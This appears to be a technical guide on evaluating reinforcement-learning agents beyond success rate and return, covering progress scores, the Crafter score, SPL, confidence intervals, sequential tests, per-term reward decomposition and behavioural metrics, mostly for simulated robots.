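In the *X2Real Technical Report*, an agent called DreamZero had a success rate of only 4.85% under conditions similar to its training, but an average progress score of 34.21 out of 100. It often completed early stages and failed later ones, so the success rate alone would greatly understate what it had learned.

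Completed stages stay complete, so a progress score has the same weakness as counting success at any moment in the episode. A robot that puts the bottle in the drawer and then knocks it out keeps its points, unless a later stage or a failure condition detects the mistake.

Progress scores can help catch errors in reported results. A successful rollout earns full marks, so the average progress score out of 100 can't be lower than the success rate in percent. One entry in the X2Real results breaks this rule. DreamZero has a success rate of 65% but a progress score of 56 for putting fruit in a basket. Either at least one of these numbers is wrong, or they come from different rollouts.

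Coarse scores can hide differences between failures. In a bowl-stacking task from another benchmark, RoboDojo, a rollout earns 15 points if two bowls are stacked and 100 if all three are stacked and the robot has returned to its starting position. The π0.5 agent failed six times and scored 15 each time. Mensah and Kress-Gazit checked each requirement separately and found failures that an engineer would fix in different ways. In one, the agent had stacked all three bowls and only the arms were out of place. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over.

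Like the return, a progress score is a weighted sum, so agents that behave differently can have the same average. An agent that finishes half its rollouts and does nothing in the others averages 5 points out of 10, and so does one that always stops halfway. Only the first would be of any use to a delivery service, because the second never completes a delivery.

Completion rates for individual stages avoid the weighting. Dong and colleagues trained a small policy on simulations in which the object suddenly moved. In one comparison, this training raised the share of trials in which the gripper lined up with the object from 10% to 45%, but first-attempt success rose only from 5% to 10%, or from one trial to two. The stage rate shows that the training helped the gripper reach the object much more often and that the remaining problem comes after that stage.

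### The Crafter score

Some environments have many goals instead of one task with stages. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. The agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus or minus 0.1 for each health point it regains or loses. The return is therefore roughly the number of achievements unlocked.

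Hafner evaluates agents by a different number. If $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement $i$, the Crafter score is

$$S = \sqrt[22]{(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_{22})}-1$$

This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero does not make the whole score zero. Hafner writes it equivalently as the exponential of the average of $\ln(1+s_i)$, minus 1. With two achievements, rates of 50% and 50% give a score of 50, while rates of 100% and 0% give $\sqrt{101 \times 1} - 1$, or about 9, although the ordinary average is 50 in both cases. Raising one rate from 0% to 1% has the same effect on the score as raising another from 49% to 99%, because both double $1+s_i$.

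The success rates $s_i$ have to be percentages. *CrafterDojo* (2025), which still reports the score alongside the return, gives the same formula without stating their unit. Entering rates of 1 and 0 instead of 100 and 0 gives 0.41, which looks like a score of 41.

In Hafner's experiments, the ranking of two standard algorithms, PPO and Rainbow, depended on whether they were compared by score or by return. The third row of the table is the sum of the 22 published success rates, which equals the average number of achievements per training episode.

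| Measure | PPO | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter score | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Return near the end of training | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Achievements per episode, all of training | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Episodes with a zombie defeated | 2.0% | 39.6% |
| Episodes with a wood pickaxe made | 21.1% | 4.8% |
| Episodes with stone collected | 3.0% | 0.2% |

Rainbow unlocks more achievements, but PPO gets further along the sequence that leads to better tools. Rainbow is also ahead over the whole of training (third row), so the reversal isn't caused by the score covering all training episodes while the return covers only the last tenth of training. The gaps are small, however, and the returns are uncertain by more than the difference between them (±1.2 and ±1.3, with ten training runs per algorithm).

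Hafner argues that raising the success rate for collecting a diamond from 0% to 1% is a meaningful improvement, while raising the rate for collecting wood from 90% to 95% is not. That is sensible for research on exploration, where a rare success shows that the agent can find a behaviour at all. It would be a poor way to choose a household robot, since an owner gains very little from one that loads the dishwasher once in a hundred tries. Hafner also acknowledges that the score measures something agents optimise only indirectly, which can change their ranking.

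### Path efficiency

Two agents that always reach the goal can still differ in how far they travel. Anderson and colleagues proposed combining success and distance in a measure called success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{S_1 e_1 + S_2 e_2 + \dots + S_N e_N}{N}, \qquad e_i = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

In episode $i$ of $N$, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the agent's path. The path ratio $e_i$ compares the two lengths. A success on the shortest path counts as 1, a success on a path twice as long counts as 0.5, and a failure counts as 0.

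SPL can rank agents in the opposite order from success rate. Suppose agent A succeeds in 90% of episodes but always takes a path twice as long as necessary, while agent B succeeds in 60% and always takes the shortest path. A's SPL is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and B's is 0.60. SPL therefore ranks B higher, even though B fails four times as often. That ranking is right only if a failed trip is not much worse than a long one, which is clearly not the case for a robot carrying medicine.

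The shortest path is also not always the best one. If a robot walks 12 metres around a group of people instead of 10 metres through the middle of them, its SPL for that episode drops from 1 to 0.83. To encourage such detours, an evaluator can report SPL alongside the safe success rate, which is the fraction of rollouts that succeed without a safety violation. A longer path can also be faster. A wheeled robot may arrive sooner by taking a wide curve than by making tight turns around every obstacle, but the extra distance lowers its SPL. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) therefore weights success by completion time instead.

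Batra and colleagues list further faults, even though they keep SPL for their own benchmark:

- **Near misses:** An agent that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the permitted distance gets the same 0 as one that never moves.
- **Noise:** If an agent tends to stop right at the edge of the permitted zone, nearly identical paths score close to 1 or exactly 0, and the evaluator needs many episodes to get a stable average.
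- **Turning:** An agent can spin around at every step without penalty, because spinning adds no distance.
- **Path length:** A detour of 1 metre reduces SPL to 0.67 on a 2-metre path but only to 0.95 on a 20-metre path, so scores from buildings of different sizes are not comparable.

Reporting the success rate and the path ratio $e_i$ separately avoids having to weigh failures against long paths. When comparing two agents, the ratio should be computed only from episodes that both completed. Otherwise an agent that succeeds only in simple rooms, where it is hard to take a wrong turn, will look efficient. Anderson and colleagues also suggest reporting the final distance to the goal, which distinguishes agents that nearly reached it from agents that never left the start.

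### How precise a success rate is

Suppose one agent succeeds in 18 of 20 rollouts and another in 14. Their success rates of 90% and 70% look far apart, but 20 rollouts say little about either agent's true rate. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate $\hat p$ over $n$ independent rollouts, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

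with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For 18 of 20 the interval is about 70% to 97%, and for 14 of 20 it is about 48% to 85%.

Two agents can differ in true success rate even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24 here, meaning that equally good agents would show a difference at least this large in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. With 100 rollouts each and the same observed success rates, the intervals would no longer overlap, at about 83% to 94% and 60% to 78%.

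A 100% success rate also needs a confidence interval. The 95% Wilson interval for 20 successes in 20 rollouts starts at 84%, so an agent that never failed in the test could still fail about one time in six. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a zero-width interval here and is unsuitable for rates near 0% or 100%.

### Stopping a comparison early

A simulator can often run hundreds of rollouts quickly, but large policies and detailed physics make some simulations slow, and trials on physical robots are slower still. When trials are slow, running a few, testing for a difference, and running more only if there isn't one can save time. With an ordinary test, however, this raises the chance of a false positive, because each test is another opportunity for a difference to appear by luck.

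Sequential tests allow the evaluator to look after every trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one that works with any score between 0 and 1, including partial progress. It keeps a running number $X$, which measures the evidence that a new agent is better than an old one and starts at 1. In each round, both agents attempt the task, and the evaluator updates

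$$X \leftarrow X\,\bigl(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are their scores and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the update. The test may adjust $\xi$ using earlier rounds but not the current one. The evaluator declares the new agent better if $X$ reaches 20. If the new agent is in fact no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20.

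If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, a round in which both agents fail leaves $X$ unchanged. With graded scores, the new agent might get 0.8 and the old one 0.4 in the same round, which multiplies $X$ by 1.2 if $\xi$ is 0.5. Graded scores can therefore provide evidence from rounds that would count as ties under binary scoring.

Snyder and colleagues applied this to existing data on ten robot manipulation tasks. For each task, they compared a policy with broad pretraining to one trained from scratch on that task alone. The table gives the total number of rollouts for both policies. The middle column uses STEP, the most efficient earlier sequential test for successes and failures.

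| Setting | Fixed number of rollouts | Sequential, success or failure | Sequential, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, five tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robot, five tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Using graded scores took 70% fewer simulated rollouts than the fixed number and 53% fewer than STEP. On the physical robot, it took 43% and 24% fewer. In simulation, 400 of the 598 rollouts with graded scores went to one task on which neither method found a difference. The other four tasks took 198 rollouts with graded scores and 880 with STEP, so the saving was larger where the test reached a decision. On the physical robot, graded scores were also enough to distinguish the policies on two tasks where 50 success-or-failure results per policy were not.

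The two tests measure different things, however. The graded test shows that the new agent makes more progress on average, but it may not finish more often. The fixed budgets of 200 simulated and 50 physical rollouts per policy and task were also somewhat arbitrary, so the reduction in rollouts would differ against another baseline.

### Success rate as the headline

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, argue that robotics relies too heavily on success rate. They ask researchers to describe the test conditions exactly, report several measures alongside success, analyse the results statistically and describe how the robot failed. They focus mainly on physical robots, but their advice is easier to follow in a simulator, where the harness already has the necessary state. In tests on 36 simulated tasks, Mensah and Kress-Gazit's monitoring tool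 made each run about 18% slower without changing the agent's actions.

There is still a good case for putting success rate first. It does not depend on how many points a designer gives for opening a drawer, and an agent cannot raise it by doing the easy half of a task more reliably. People who use a robot mostly care whether it finishes the job. X Square Robot keeps final success as its primary measure for these tasks, even though its detailed progress score correlated somewhat more strongly between simulation and the real robot than success did (0.84 versus 0.74 over eight tasks).

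A headline success rate should come with the full condition for success. On the two-mug task, "90% success" is too vague for another laboratory to test. A testable version would say that both mugs were within 30 mm of the plate centres and still there one second later, on the first attempt and within 60 seconds, in 45 of 50 rollouts.

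## Splitting the return into its reward terms

Someone has to write a success condition for each task, whereas the reward terms are already in the simulator's code. At every step the simulator computes each term separately but returns only the weighted sum. Recording the terms separately takes little work and shows how much each one contributed to an agent's return. Finding out which terms drive the agent's decisions takes more work, and they can be quite different from the terms that contributed most to the return.

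### Term returns and rescoring

The procedure has four steps:

1. Make the simulator return a vector at each step, with the unweighted value of one term in each entry.
2. Sum each entry over the rollout.
3. If the software stores only weighted terms, divide each sum by its weight.
4. Report each result in physical units where it has them, such as joules or number of collisions.

Standard tools cover the second step. For example, PyTorch's *RewardSum* keeps a running total per episode for any list of named rewards. The third step fails for a term with a weight of zero, so storing unweighted values from the start is safer.

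Let $r_{i,t}$ be the unweighted value of term $i$ at step $t$, let $w_i$ be its weight, and let $G_i$ be its sum over the episode, the term return. The return is then

$$G = \sum_t \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t} = \sum_i w_i \sum_t r_{i,t} = \sum_i w_i\, G_i$$

The middle step only changes the order of addition, which works because the weights stay fixed during the episode. The same holds for averages over many rollouts, and for discounted returns if every term has the same discount factor.

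An evaluator can therefore rescore agents from different projects under one set of weights without running them again. Suppose one team trains a delivery robot with 10 points per parcel and −1 per collision, and another uses 5 and −4. The first team's agent delivers two parcels with eight collisions, and the second team's delivers three with one collision. Their reported returns are nearly equal, at 12 and 11. Under the first team's weights, the returns are 12 and 29, and under the second team's, they are −22 and 11.

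In this example the second agent is better on both terms, so it has the higher total under any weights that reward parcels and penalise collisions. When each agent is better on a different term, a trade-off curve is more informative than any single total. Rescoring covers only the agents' existing behaviour, and an agent trained under the new weights might behave very differently.

### Checking the units of logged terms

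Training software often rescales reward terms before logging them. The *Rewards* page in the documentation for mjlab, an open-source framework for training simulated robots, describes two such steps. By default, mjlab multiplies each term by the duration of a time step, so that a simulator running at 200 steps per second gives about the same return as one running at 50. It then divides each term's sum over the episode by the episode's duration. The logged number is therefore an average reward per second, so a robot that falls after two seconds can have the same logged tracking reward as one that walks for twenty.

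Dividing by the weight also doesn't always produce a physical unit. Walking robots usually get a reward for moving at a commanded velocity, and many frameworks, including LeggedGym-Ex, compute it as an exponential of the velocity error $e$, such as

$$r = \exp(-e^2/\sigma^2)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls off. The result is a number between 0 and 1, and its average does not determine the average error. With $\sigma$ = 0.5 m/s, a robot that is always off by 0.5 m/s earns 0.37 per step. One that is exactly right half the time and off by 1.1 m/s the other half earns about 0.50, although its average error is larger (0.55 m/s).

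The harness should therefore log the error itself. mjlab has separate terms for this called metrics, which have no weight and do not affect training. It averages them over the episode and suggests using them for contact forces, energy consumption and tracking error.

### A quadruped that earned more and tracked worse

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) documents more than 70 experiments in training a simulated four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints to follow velocity commands on rough terrain. Claude, a language model, ran most of the experiments and adjusted the reward weights between them, while a person set the general direction.

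Two of the reward terms measure tracking, one for linear velocity and one for turning. Their weights were 7.0 and 3.5 in the run that tracked best. Raising them to 8.0 and 4.0 increased the total reward from 153.4 to 174.1, but it also increased the velocity error by about 7%, from 0.263 to 0.282. The paper gives no unit for the error, but it is presumably metres per second.

| Run | Distinguishing setting | Total reward | Velocity error |
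|---|---|---|---|
| exp066 | Tracking weights 8.0/4.0 | 174.1 | 0.282 |
| exp043 | Gait weight 1.0 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| exp053 | Stronger body-height penalty | 161.9 | 0.275 |
| exp052 | Gait weight 0.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| exp063 | Gait weight 0.5, stronger height, tilt and foot-timing penalties | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| exp058 | As exp063, with a weaker foot-timing penalty | 153.0 | 0.266 |

Someone choosing by total reward would pick the run with the largest error of the six, and would rank the most accurate one fifth.

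The new weights account for the whole gain. In exp063, essentially all of the total reward comes from tracking, and the penalties subtract a little. A robot that walked as before would therefore have scored about 153.4 × 8/7, or 175, under the new weights. The retrained robot scored 174.1. Khandelwal and Gupta similarly check an earlier change, from 5.0/2.5 to 7.0/3.5, which raised total reward from about 116 to about 155. Dividing the tracking term by its weight gave about 0.88 both before and after the change.

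The paper also reports that velocity error falls as reward rises during training, and takes this as confirmation that the reward matches the tracking objective. That is reasonable within one run, where the weights are fixed, but it doesn't support comparisons between runs with different weights.

Some of the paper's numbers conflict. Its account of the individual runs gives a velocity error of 0.29 for the best run at weights of 5.0/2.5 and at most 0.275 for the runs at 7.0/3.5, so the stronger weights look better. Its section on reward scale reports about 0.29 for the weaker weights and 0.32 for the stronger ones, so there the stronger weights look worse. The figures may come from different points in training, since the 5.0/2.5 result is from iteration 991 and the others are from iteration 2,000. The 8.0/4.0 comparison does not depend on this discrepancy, but its difference of 0.019 could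 be partly luck. The paper reports five reproductions of exp063, and the replay in its table matches the original to the last printed digit. That suggests a reused seed, in which case the replays show that the computation is repeatable but not how much the error varies between seeds.

The units of the logged terms also need checking. At the end of exp063, linear tracking contributes about 6, turning about 2.7 and the largest penalty about −0.4. These add up to roughly 8, while the total reward is 153.4. If the terms are rates per second, as in mjlab, the two figures agree for episodes a little under 20 seconds long. Reading the terms as episode sums would make most of the reward seem to be missing.

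A second type of controller, HIM (hybrid internal model), was trained on the same terrain and reward as a PPO agent. Like the PPO agent, it survived most episodes to the time limit, but it did so by standing still. Its velocity error stayed above 1.4, compared with less than 0.3 for PPO. In this case survival was the misleading measure, while total reward revealed the difference (3.1 for HIM and 65.6 for PPO). Khandelwal and Gupta stress that this result concerns one implementation of HIM in one project.

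### One value function per term

Term returns record what happened over an episode. An evaluator needs the agent's value estimates to see what it expected when it chose an action. A Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Many training algorithms train a neural network, called the critic, to estimate this function, and adjust the policy towards actions the critic assigns high values.

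MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train a critic with one output per reward term. Expected values add up just as sums do, so the total is again a weighted sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

Each $Q_i$ must estimate returns under the policy that the agent actually follows. An older approach trained each term's critic as if the agent would pursue only that term from the next step onwards. A critic for parcels would then estimate returns for a robot that ignores collisions, and a critic for collisions would estimate them for a robot that never delivers anything again. Russell and Zimdars showed in 2003 that this approach can produce a worse policy, as *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) recounts.

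MacGlashan and colleagues applied the idea to SAC, which adds a bonus for keeping actions somewhat random so that the agent continues to explore. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a policy that seeks out high values will also seek out the critic's overestimates. Their version, SAC-D, repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of stored transitions, each with a state, an action, the vector of reward terms and the next state.
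2. Sample an action for the next state from the current policy, and add the randomness bonus to the vector as one more term.
3. Compute the weighted total value of that next action under slowly updated copies of both critics, and select the copy with the lower total.
4. Set a target for each term: its reward now plus $\gamma$ times the selected copy's estimate of that term's future value.
5. Move each term's prediction in both critics towards its target.
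6. Adjust the policy to raise the weighted total, again using the lower of the two estimates, and move the copies slightly towards the current critics.

The third step matters because a naive version, which takes the lower estimate separately for each term, can produce a total below both critics' totals. For example, if one critic predicts 5 for progress and −3 for collisions, its total is 2. If the other predicts 4 and −1, its total is 3. Taking the lower estimate for each term gives 4 and −3, for a total of 1.

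MacGlashan and colleagues also tested SAC-D with CAGrad, a method for when improving one reward term's prediction worsens another's. CAGrad reweights the updates to favour the term that would improve least.

They compared the variants with ordinary SAC on eight standard simulated tasks: Lunar Lander, two versions of Bipedal Walker, Hopper, Half Cheetah, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid. They trained each algorithm ten times per task and evaluated each final policy over ten episodes. SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC on the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the normalised scores), though with a wider spread. The naive version was clearly worse.

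Without CAGrad, SAC-D did about as well as SAC on most tasks but failed badly on Ant. Even an untrained Ant agent rarely ends an episode early, so the stored data contained few early endings, and the critic made very large errors on them. In ordinary SAC these errors may partly cancel, because the reward for forward progress is positive and the penalty for moving the joints is negative. Removing early endings from the task mostly closed the gap between SAC-D and SAC.

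Getting this extra information also slows training. On the harder Bipedal Walker, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142 and SAC-D with CAGrad only 26. The slowdown with CAGrad is large for a diagnostic tool, so plain SAC-D is probably the better first choice where it trains well.

### Influence: large values that change nothing

A reward term can make up most of an agent's expected return without affecting the agent's actions. Suppose a delivery robot is approaching a corner. Its expected reward from the parcel is 9 points whichever way it steers, while its expected collision penalty ranges from −0.5 to −3 depending on the angle. The robot's steering then depends on the collision term, even though the parcel term is much larger.

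MacGlashan and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call influence. Ideally, they would train a second agent without the term and compare its actions, but that would take a new training run for every term. They instead compare the direction in which the full critic would push the current action $\bar a$ with the direction after removing term $i$:

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\bigl\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a) \bigr\rVert = \lambda\,\bigl\lVert w_i \nabla_a Q_i(s,\bar a)\bigr\rVert$$

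Here $\lambda$ is a step size, $\nabla_a$ is the slope with respect to the action, and $Q_{\neg i}$ is the weighted sum of all the other terms. The second form follows because $Q$ and $Q_{\neg i}$ differ only by $w_i Q_i$. A term's influence therefore depends on how steeply its weighted value changes around the chosen action, so a term whose value is high but flat has no influence. Dividing each term's influence by the sum over all terms gives its fractional influence.

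If the agent has found the exact peak of the total value, and the action is not at the limit of its range, the slopes of all the terms sum to zero. No term can then have more than half of the fractional influence, and if there are only two terms, each has exactly half, whatever their weights. The measure is most useful when there are several terms, or for comparing the same term across situations.

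In one rollout of the harder Bipedal Walker, the reward for moving forward had much more influence than the penalty for falling, except when the robot was close to falling into a pit and when it got stuck at an obstacle. Once it was stuck and could no longer move forward, the falling penalty had more influence, so the robot stood still. A return of, say, 150 for a failed rollout would not show that the agent was only avoiding a fall by the end.

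In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad, the influence of each reward term changed over training. The crash penalty mattered a lot at first and less later. The reward for landing hardly mattered in the earliest stage. The shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout, which MacGlashan and colleagues interpret as possible overreliance on hints from the designer.

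### Finding faults with term values

Comparing predicted and actual values for each reward term can also locate a fault. A Lunar Lander agent landed successfully, but its predictions for the landing reward stayed flat at the end of the episode while the true value rose. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the reward, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait, so the value network could not predict how much of the wait remained. A new value network received the time since the craft stopped moving as an extra input. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the correlation between predicted and actual values rose from 0.52 to nearly 1.00, and the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05.

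The critic also sometimes predicted positive values for the crash term, which can never be positive. Forcing the prediction to stay at or below zero made it easier to interpret but did not improve the agent.

The last case did change how the agent learned. Early in training on the harder Bipedal Walker, a robot that moves at random falls far more often than it makes progress, and agents tended to stand still. The falling penalty had the most influence then, and the predicted value of moving forward was near zero. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it towards 1 during training, and the agents made significantly more forward progress over the first 200,000 updates. Knox and colleagues had proposed the same kind of schedule for collision penalties in driving.

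The people who built the tool chose these demonstrations on well-known tasks, and SAC-D eventually learns good policies on both tasks without the fixes. The cases show that term values can point to a cause, but how often they would do so in a new project is an open question.

If an agent has only an ordinary critic, an evaluator can still estimate each term's value by running many rollouts from the same state and averaging that term's discounted sum. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this for an industrial control task with four connected water tanks. A language model rewrites the reward code to return each term separately, and the system then simulates forward to show which terms the agent will earn and when. An evaluator can check with one line of code that the rewritten terms add up to the original reward at every step.

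### Explaining a single choice

Term values can also explain why an agent preferred one action to another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis et al., 2019) proposed two forms of explanation, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces through many later systems. One of them, the reward-difference explanation, subtracts the term values of one action from those of the other. The table applies it to an invented choice between two routes, using term values that already include the weights.

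| Term | Short route | Detour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 9.0 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| Battery | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Collisions | −3.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |

The robot takes the short route even though its expected loss from collisions is 2 points higher. With twenty terms, a table like this becomes hard to read, so the second form, the minimal sufficient explanation, keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the parcel term is enough, because its advantage of 2.5 exceeds the total disadvantage of 2.0. This shorter version leaves out the collision row, which is the most important one for a safety review.

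Tests with people give moderate support for reward decomposition as a way to explain agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) divided 124 non-experts into four groups that watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Only the group that saw both bars showing the predicted reward of each type and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect the agent's choice, understood the agent significantly better than the group given no explanation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found in two user studies that reward decomposition was more useful for identifying an agent's priorities than a summary of its behaviour in important situations. Adding the summary helped further when two agents' priorities differed only slightly.

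Such studies mostly test whether laypeople can recover what an agent values. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), for instance, participants saw an agent in four situations and then predicted which of two reward terms it preferred. An engineer, by contrast, usually knows the weights already and wants to find a fault.

### Where the split breaks down

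The split described above requires the reward to be a weighted sum of its terms. Each term can be any function, but if the reward multiplies progress by a safety factor, it can't be written as a weighted sum of the two. Clipping the total also breaks the sum, and is easier to miss. LeggedGym-Ex has an option that replaces a negative total with zero, so a step with weighted terms of 0.2 and −0.5 contributes 0 to the return instead of −0.3. The harness should compare the weighted sum of the term returns with the actual return and report any difference.

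Term values can also lose their meaning when an algorithm transforms them. Fatemi and Tavakoli's method can split rewards into channels, for example by size, and passes each channel's value through a separate nonlinear function. They warn that a channel's value has no meaning until it is combined with the others.

Even in a plain sum, the terms are rarely independent. Walking faster usually takes more energy, so an evaluator has to check speed before treating the energy term as waste. An evaluator also can't learn much from a term's return about the effect of changing its weight. In the quadruped study, halving the weight of the gait term, which rewards a regular stepping pattern, slightly improved velocity tracking in the combined settings, even though the tracking weights were unchanged.

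Shaping terms are the hardest to interpret alone. Some of them pay for each step's reduction in the distance $d$ to a goal, and over an undiscounted episode these payments collapse to the difference between start and end:

$$(d_0 - d_1) + (d_1 - d_2) + \dots + (d_{T-1} - d_T) = d_0 - d_T$$

A robot that drives up to the goal and returns to its starting point therefore has a term return of zero, the same as one that never moved.

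Splitting the return also doesn't help with a goal that has no reward term, such as delivering parcels intact. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide to training language models, recommends first checking the reward components and auditing behaviour when reward rises while evaluation results fall. Checking the components can reveal a term that has grown at the expense of the others, but crushed parcels would only show up in the audit.

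## Measuring how the agent behaves

Two delivery robots can both bring every parcel intact to the right door, even if one drives smoothly along the pavement and the other lurches, strains its motors and drives at the edge of the road. Their success rates are equal, and their returns may be too unless the reward includes terms for lurching and straining. To tell the robots apart, an evaluator has to measure how they behave as well as what they achieve.

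### Motion, effort and limits

The usual measures for physical agents use quantities the simulator already computes. In the table, a rollout has $T$ steps of $\Delta t$ seconds. At step $t$, the robot has position $x_t$, velocity $v_t$ and commanded velocity $v_t^*$, and the policy outputs action $a_t$. Joint $j$ has torque $\tau_{j,t}$ and turning speed $\omega_{j,t}$. The robot has mass $m$ and travels distance $d$, and $g$ is 9.81 m/s².

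| Measure | Formula | Unit | Detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert v_t - v_t^* \rVert^2}$ | m/s | Failure to follow commands |
| Action rate | Mean of $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert / \Delta t$ | Action units per second | Flickering commands |
| Jerk | Mean of $\lVert x_{t+3} - 3x_{t+2} + 3x_{t+1} - x_t \rVert / \Delta t^3$ | m/s³ | Abrupt changes in acceleration |
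| Energy | $E = \sum_t \sum_j \lvert \tau_{j,t}\,\omega_{j,t} \rvert\, \Delta t$ | Joules | Mechanical effort |
| Cost of transport | $E / (m g d)$ | None | Effort for the weight and distance moved |
| Time near limits | Share of steps with a joint in the last 5% of its range, or a motor above 95% of its maximum torque | Percent | Motion with no reserve left |

An agent can have low jerk but a high action rate. A heavy arm smooths out rapidly changing commands, so its hand may move with little jerk even when its motors receive a signal that would wear out real gears.

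Jerk is very sensitive to the sampling rate. An error of 0.1 mm in one recorded position produces a jerk error of at least 800 m/s³ at 200 steps per second, but only 12.5 m/s³ at 50. Comparing jerk between two agents therefore requires the same time step and the same smoothing.

The energy formula leaves out the energy a motor uses to hold a joint still. A motor supporting a raised arm does no mechanical work because the joint isn't turning, but a real motor still draws current. Evaluators who care about battery life often add the sum of squared torques, a rough proxy for heat in the motors.

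A robot that stands still, as the quadruped trained with HIM did, has almost no jerk and uses very little energy. Its cost of transport is still high, because that metric divides energy by distance. A 12 kg robot that uses 600 J to walk 10 m has a cost of transport of 0.51. If it uses 120 J but covers only 1 m, its cost of transport is 1.02, and the value grows without limit as the distance approaches zero.

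### Counting events and actions

Many kinds of behaviour are easiest to measure by counting. The harness can record how many times an event happens per episode, per kilometre or per hour, and the share of steps on which the agent chooses each action.

Wang, Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *Benchmarking Lane-changing Decision-making for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained cars on a simulated three-lane highway with the algorithms D3QN, A2C and PPO. All three reached a similar level of reward in training, but the resulting agents drove very differently in random test traffic.

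| Measure | D3QN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes per episode | 2.07 | 0.02 | 2.15 |
| Average speed (km/h) | 38.1 | 28.5 | 42.2 |

The A2C agent had almost stopped changing lanes and stayed behind slower cars, which is less surprising given the reward. At each decision, the agent earned 0.2 points times its speed as a fraction of 60 km/h, but if it changed lanes it lost 1 point and received no speed reward for that decision. Speeding up from 28.5 to 42.2 km/h adds about 0.05 points per decision, so the agent needs more than 20 decisions at the higher speed to make up for one lane change. The habit was still a problem, because the agent hit the stationary car in all 25 tests that placed one in its lane.

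Counts and frequencies are more informative when the harness splits them by situation. A car that waits on 30% of its steps may be waiting at red lights or blocking a green one, and the overall percentage is the same in both cases.

### Where the agent spends its time

An occupancy measure is the share of time an agent spends in each region of the state space. The regions can be places, but they can also be ranges of speed or battery charge. Write $d_A(s)$ for the share of steps that agent A spends in region $s$. A simple distance between two agents is the total variation distance, which is the share of time one would have to reassign to turn one distribution into the other:

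$$\text{TV}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s \lvert d_A(s) - d_B(s) \rvert$$

In an invented example, three robots carry parcels down a warehouse aisle with three lanes, whose centres are 2 m apart. All three robots deliver the same number of parcels, have no collisions, and have the same return.

| Agent | Lane by the wall | Middle lane | Lane by the workers | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20 |
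| B | 0% | 20% | 80% | 20 |
| C | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20 |

The total variation distance is 0.8 between A and B and 0.6 between A and C. C looks nearly as different from A as B does because the formula treats all lanes as equally far apart. An optimal transport distance also accounts for how far the time has to move between lanes. Turning A into B requires moving 80% of the time by 4 m, so the distance is 3.2 m. Turning A into C requires moving 60% by 2 m, so the distance is 1.2 m. All three have identical returns, but B spends most of its time beside people, while A and C spend none there.

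*Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Nkhumise, 2026) uses distances between occupancy measures to study training. Each update changes the policy's occupancy measure, so training traces a path. The thesis compares the length of that path with the shortest route from the first policy to the last. A path much longer than the shortest route means that the algorithm took many detours before it found a good policy.

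Occupancy ignores order. A robot that patrols clockwise and one that patrols anticlockwise visit the same places equally often. To separate them, the harness can start both agents from the same state and average the gap between their positions at each step:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert x_t^A - x_t^B \rVert$$

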